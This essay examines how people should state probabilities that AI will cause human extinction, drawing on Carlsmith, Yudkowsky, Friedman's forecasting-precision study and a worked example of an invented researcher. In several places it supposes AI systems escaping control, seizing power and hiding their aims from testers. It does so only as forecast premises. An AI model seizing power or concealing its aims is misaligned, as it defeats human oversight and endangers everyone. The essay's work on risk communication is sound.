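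Readers can also learn from a number roughly where AI ranks among someone's concerns, provided that she has named an event and a date. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over ten years. A 10% chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people in that time is an expected 830 million deaths. On Hubinger's estimate, AI is therefore a bigger threat to life over the next decade than all other causes of death combined. LeCun ranks the risk without a number by comparing it with nuclear war, and a politician would learn more about LeCun's priorities from that comparison than from "less than 1%".

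Readers learn very little from small differences between published estimates. Christiano's estimates differed by a factor of two and a half depending on which outcome he was describing, which is as large as the gap between Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%. The gap between either figure and one in a million is far too large for wording alone to explain. A reader who sees that Hubinger says over 10%, Khan 15% and Amodei 25% can tell that all three take the possibility seriously, but not which of them is the most worried.

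## What should a public estimate say?

Words can mislead as badly as numbers, although people who worry about AI could avoid most of these misreadings by calling the risk "serious" and giving no number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, and it failed.

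In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock reports that "some chance" can mean anything from 5% to 42%, and "distinct possibility" anything from 21% to 84%. Someone who calls an AI disaster a distinct possibility can therefore claim to have been right whatever happens. Measuring a forecast's accuracy generally requires a clearly described event and a numerical probability, and most published forecasts are vague about both, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*.

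Putting a number on the risk of human extinction helps people see where they disagree, even though nobody will ever score the forecast. This was one of Carlsmith's main reasons for publishing his estimates. He thought rough probabilities would communicate his best guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree with him productively.

An exchange below Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) shows how specific numbers make a claim testable. Rob Bensinger of MIRI repeated his 2017 claim that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% probability to an existential catastrophe from unsolved technical problems with AI. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubted it and asked if Bensinger wanted to bet. They discussed settling the matter with a survey, and Shah linked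 to the results a month later. If Bensinger had written only that most experts were very worried, the claim would have been too vague to bet on.

### The case against invented numbers

Yudkowsky sets out the opposing case in Read the Sequences' *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. His example is a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety argument was wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if it was. Multiplying these gives at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world.

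Yudkowsky would have accepted this reasoning if it had been stated in words instead of numbers. He objects that neither number was calculated, so they gave shaky reasoning an "undue air of authority". They also made it seem that another physics paper could lower the risk, although the speaker could have raised the same doubt about any paper. He would rather debate a general rule against experiments that nobody can prove safe, because people would then remember more of the relevant cases.

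He is right that nobody had measured either number. But a new paper can reduce the doubt if it offers a separate argument, as the collider's safety case did. Someone who puts a number on the doubt could also say how much each argument should lower it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that intuition may do better without numbers. A baseball player who tried to calculate the probability of each landing spot would probably miss the catch. But a player's intuition is good because he has caught thousands of balls. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, so intuition about them may be no more accurate than a made-up percentage.

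Yudkowsky concedes that putting feelings into numbers can expose inconsistencies, and he describes one of his own. He would be more alarmed by a lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he doubts he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider won't destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He leaves the inconsistency alone because changing a number to remove it wouldn't make him more accurate.

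A published estimate also pulls later ones towards it. For example, four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave his incentives premise exactly 80%, the same as he did. This is harder to avoid, because people who have already read an estimate can't give an independent one.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement avoided all these problems by giving no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. That makes it a good joint declaration, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a $400 billion programme is worth its cost, and nobody can tell from it whether the signatories have since become more worried.

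People who have worked through the question should therefore usually give a number and explain it. Anyone else can say they haven't done so, as Neel Nanda did, which will mislead fewer people than picking 10% because it sounds moderate.

### How much precision is worth having

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made less precise. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, from a tournament held from 2011 to 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used a word or phrase instead of a number. With two categories, for instance, every forecast below 50% became 25%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

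| Categories | All forecasters: mean (median) loss of accuracy | Superforecasters: mean (median) loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three, such as low, medium and high | 12% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two, likely and unlikely | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |

The largest figures make rounding look more harmful than it is. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen. Her squared error is 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625, 156 times as much. A few such questions can dominate the mean, so the medians are a better guide.

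Even the medians show that using only two or three categories loses a lot of information. But most forecasters lost less than 1% with seven categories that had agreed limits. That figure assumes readers know the limits and interpret each phrase as the middle of its range, which Kennedy did not do.

The results for very low probabilities matter most for AI. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14%, so Carlsmith's 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and Thorstad's 0.00002% would all be rounded to 7%. Rounding forecasts in that category made superforecasters' scores 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5%, so their distinctions between low probabilities added little or nothing on a typical question.

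Such distinctions also barely affect the Brier score. If no catastrophe happens, someone who said 7% scores only 0.005 points worse than someone who said 0.38%. But in a cost-benefit calculation, eliminating a 7% risk is worth 18 times as much as eliminating a 0.38% risk. If anyone can estimate low probabilities that precisely, the precision is therefore more valuable for decisions about extinction than the study's scores suggest.

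The study by Friedman and colleagues doesn't show whether anybody can make such fine distinctions about AI catastrophe. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and no question took many years to settle. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts over longer periods. They found that an hour's training and working in a team both helped people make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference. This is encouraging for forecasters who will find out how they did, but nobody can practise forecasting human extinction and check the results. It is sensible for a forecaster to say 10% rather than 12%, since nobody has demonstrated the ability to justify a figure like 11.7%.

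### What a speaker commits herself to

Someone who says "there is a 10% chance" is telling other people what to expect, so she needs better grounds than if she said "my credence is 10%", which describes her own belief and is true if she is sincere.

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in her 2018 book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence can amount to knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can. Many philosophers also think that people should assert only what they know. If both views are right, a forecaster can properly say there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without knowing whether it will happen, but her evidence has to support the 10%. Carlsmith's 5% varied with his mood, so it would probably fail that test. He might still have known something weaker, for example that the risk was higher than one in a million.

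Few people will hold interviews to that standard, and Muehlhauser (2017) offers a more practical one. His guidance for Open Philanthropy recommends what he calls reasoning transparency, which means writing so that readers can tell how far to change their minds. He advises authors to open with a summary, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, expert opinion or just an intuition, as long as the author says which.

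Muehlhauser's own reports include many admissions that a scientific journal would probably cut. He estimated that developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, then explained that such numbers came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. When he published probabilities that various animals are conscious, he said he had little idea why his brain had produced those numbers and not others. He also told readers which theories he had believed before he started, so that they wouldn't think his research had persuaded him.

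Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want every forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, though they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for giving such an account, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that present only researchers' combined numbers.

Telling readers that an estimate has weak support does not strengthen that support. An author who writes "this is only my intuition" has done what Muehlhauser asks, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say she has given a government no reason to act.

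Even careful authors disagree about what counts as transparent. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave a chance of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" that AI would transform society within 20 years. Muehlhauser cites this as a good example of stating confidence. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Bensinger uses the same sentence as an example of what not to do, because readers never learn the best guess and remember the lowest number. Bensinger has the better argument. "At least 10%" may be all that a speaker needs to justify a policy, but a listener who wants to know what the speaker believes also needs the best guess. Hubinger's "more than 10%" omits it too.

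### Do company heads and officials owe more?

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who predicts the odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore the prediction. But an official who bases a restriction on a forecast has to justify the restriction to the public, and she can't do that unless the forecaster has explained the number to her. By this reasoning, Lina Khan had little need to explain her 15% estimate when she mentioned it in conversation, but she would have had to explain it thoroughly if her agency had based a rule on it.

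The heads of AI companies make decisions that could expose everyone to the risk. They have seen test results that outsiders haven't, and their estimates depend partly on their own plans. When Amodei says 25%, only he can explain how much of that comes from his own company's models and what number would make him stop building them. He also has a financial interest in what people believe.

The main argument against a stricter duty is that it might silence the people it applies to. If a chief executive had to defend every premise whenever he mentioned a probability, his lawyers would tell him to say nothing, and the public would lose a useful warning. Some of his evidence may be secret for good reasons, such as a weakness that hackers could exploit. Running a company also doesn't make him a better forecaster, so a long explanation might give his guess more authority than it deserves. And a private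 commentator whose number appears in many newspapers may influence policy more than most officials.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) shows how much an employee of an AI company can say. Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He also wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He disclosed that he would probably accept shares in Anthropic and so might lose money if it put safety first. Some readers thought he should refuse the shares.

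Company heads should explain more than private commentators, but mainly about things that only they know. They should say whether their estimate relies on unpublished evidence, what they are assuming about their own conduct, and what they stand to gain. If they can't share the evidence, they can say so. Muehlhauser gives the example of an author who admits that his view depends on undocumented conversations, then separates the parts of his argument that readers can check from those they can't.

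### The parts of a usable statement

A public estimate should state the event, the date and the conditions, so that people can compare it with other estimates. The most important conditions are whether the speaker assumes that advanced AI arrives and what they expect governments to do.

A listener has to know how the speaker arrived at a probability estimate to decide how far it should change her own mind. She should also know whether it is his independent impression or already allows for other people's views, and how easily new evidence would change it.

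Estimates also go out of date. If the speaker says what evidence would change his number, and by how much, listeners can revise it themselves when the evidence arrives. Finally, he should say what action he thinks the number supports, because people who give the same number can favor opposite policies.

Suppose an AI researcher called Priya tells a reporter, "My p(doom) is 10%." Priya and all her numbers are invented. Her full statement might be:

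> As of October 2026, I think there is about a 10% chance that by the end of 2050, AI systems that nobody can control will have killed most people or permanently taken power from humanity. I'm assuming countries don't agree to stop building the most capable systems. I give an 80% chance that someone builds AI that is better than the best people at science and strategy, a 40% chance that such systems then seize power on a large scale, and a 50% chance that people never get it back. Multiplying these gives 16%. I base the 80% on recent progress, and the other two numbers are mostly judgement. People I respect who have studied this average about 4%, and I give their view as much weight as my own, which brings me down to 10%. I could easily halve or double that after another week's thought. If independent testers can reliably detect by the end of 2028 when an AI system is hiding its aims, I'll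 go down to about 3%. If they can't, I'll go up to about 13%. I think there is a 30% chance that testers will be able to do this. I think 10% is high enough to justify public funding for that research and a duty to report accidents, but it doesn't settle whether we should ban such systems. I work for a company that tests AI models and would gain from both policies.

A reader who agrees with Priya except that he gives people an 80% chance of regaining power can replace her 50% chance that they don't with 20%. Her own estimate then falls from 16% to 6.4%, and averaging it with the 4% gives 5.2%. If he is collecting independent opinions, he should use her 16% and not her 10%. He can also check that the estimates she expects to hold in the future are consistent with her current 10%, because a 30% chance of 3% and a 70% chance of 13% average 10%.

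Unlike "my p(doom) is 10%", the statement lets a critic say which number he thinks is wrong and why. It is no more accurate, though. Priya may be badly wrong about the 40%, and three tidy premises may make her look more rigorous than she is, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

### One sentence for an interview

Priya's full statement takes more than a minute to read aloud, which is too long for most interviews. She could instead say, "If governments carry on as they are, I think there's about a one in ten chance that by 2050, AI we can't control will kill most people or take over permanently. That's a rough guess, and I could easily halve or double it."

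This keeps the event, the date, the main condition and a warning that the number is unstable. The event and date are in the same clause as the probability because journalists shorten and rearrange quotations, and the L.A. Times summary of Hubinger's post gave the wrong period for his number.

The sentence leaves out Priya's method, so listeners can't tell that she is fairly confident about powerful AI and much less sure what it would do. It doesn't mention that she has already adjusted for other people's views, so a listener may adjust for them again. It also omits her test for 2028, her policies and her employer. If the reporter has time for one more question, asking "What would change your mind?" would recover more of this than asking "Why 10%?", because her answer would give the public something to watch for.

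### Correcting a figure in public

When Carlsmith released his draft in April 2021, he described it as his personal "(rough, unstable) views" and not those of his employer. The label was honest, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether his estimate might move to 6% or 60%. In the comments he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. The bottom of that range is a tenth of the 1% low-end figure mentioned earlier, so his account of his uncertainty was also rough.

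When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he put a dated note in the abstract, beside the original 5% in the introduction, and at the start of the chapter on probabilities. He left the old number in place, but anyone who opens the report to quote it will see that he no longer holds it.

The note gave no reasons and no upper limit. Muehlhauser quotes a fuller correction by David Roodman, who had estimated the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. Roodman raised his best estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade and widened his 95% confidence interval from 0.0–4.0% to 0.0–11.6%. He had a statistical model and Carlsmith didn't, but anyone can give the old and new figures with a range for each, even without a model.

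Carlsmith's "double-digit" probability in 2025 is harder to compare with his earlier figures. It has no end date, and it covers the destruction of humanity's future by the technology that AI companies are building, not only the power-seeking by 2070 that he analysed in his report. It could mean that he had become more worried since 2022 or that he hadn't changed his mind.

Priya has made it easier to correct her estimate. If testers still can't detect hidden aims at the end of 2028, and nothing else has changed her mind, she can write, "I've raised my estimate from 10% to 13%, because the test I described in 2026 doesn't exist." If she stays at 10%, readers can ask her why.
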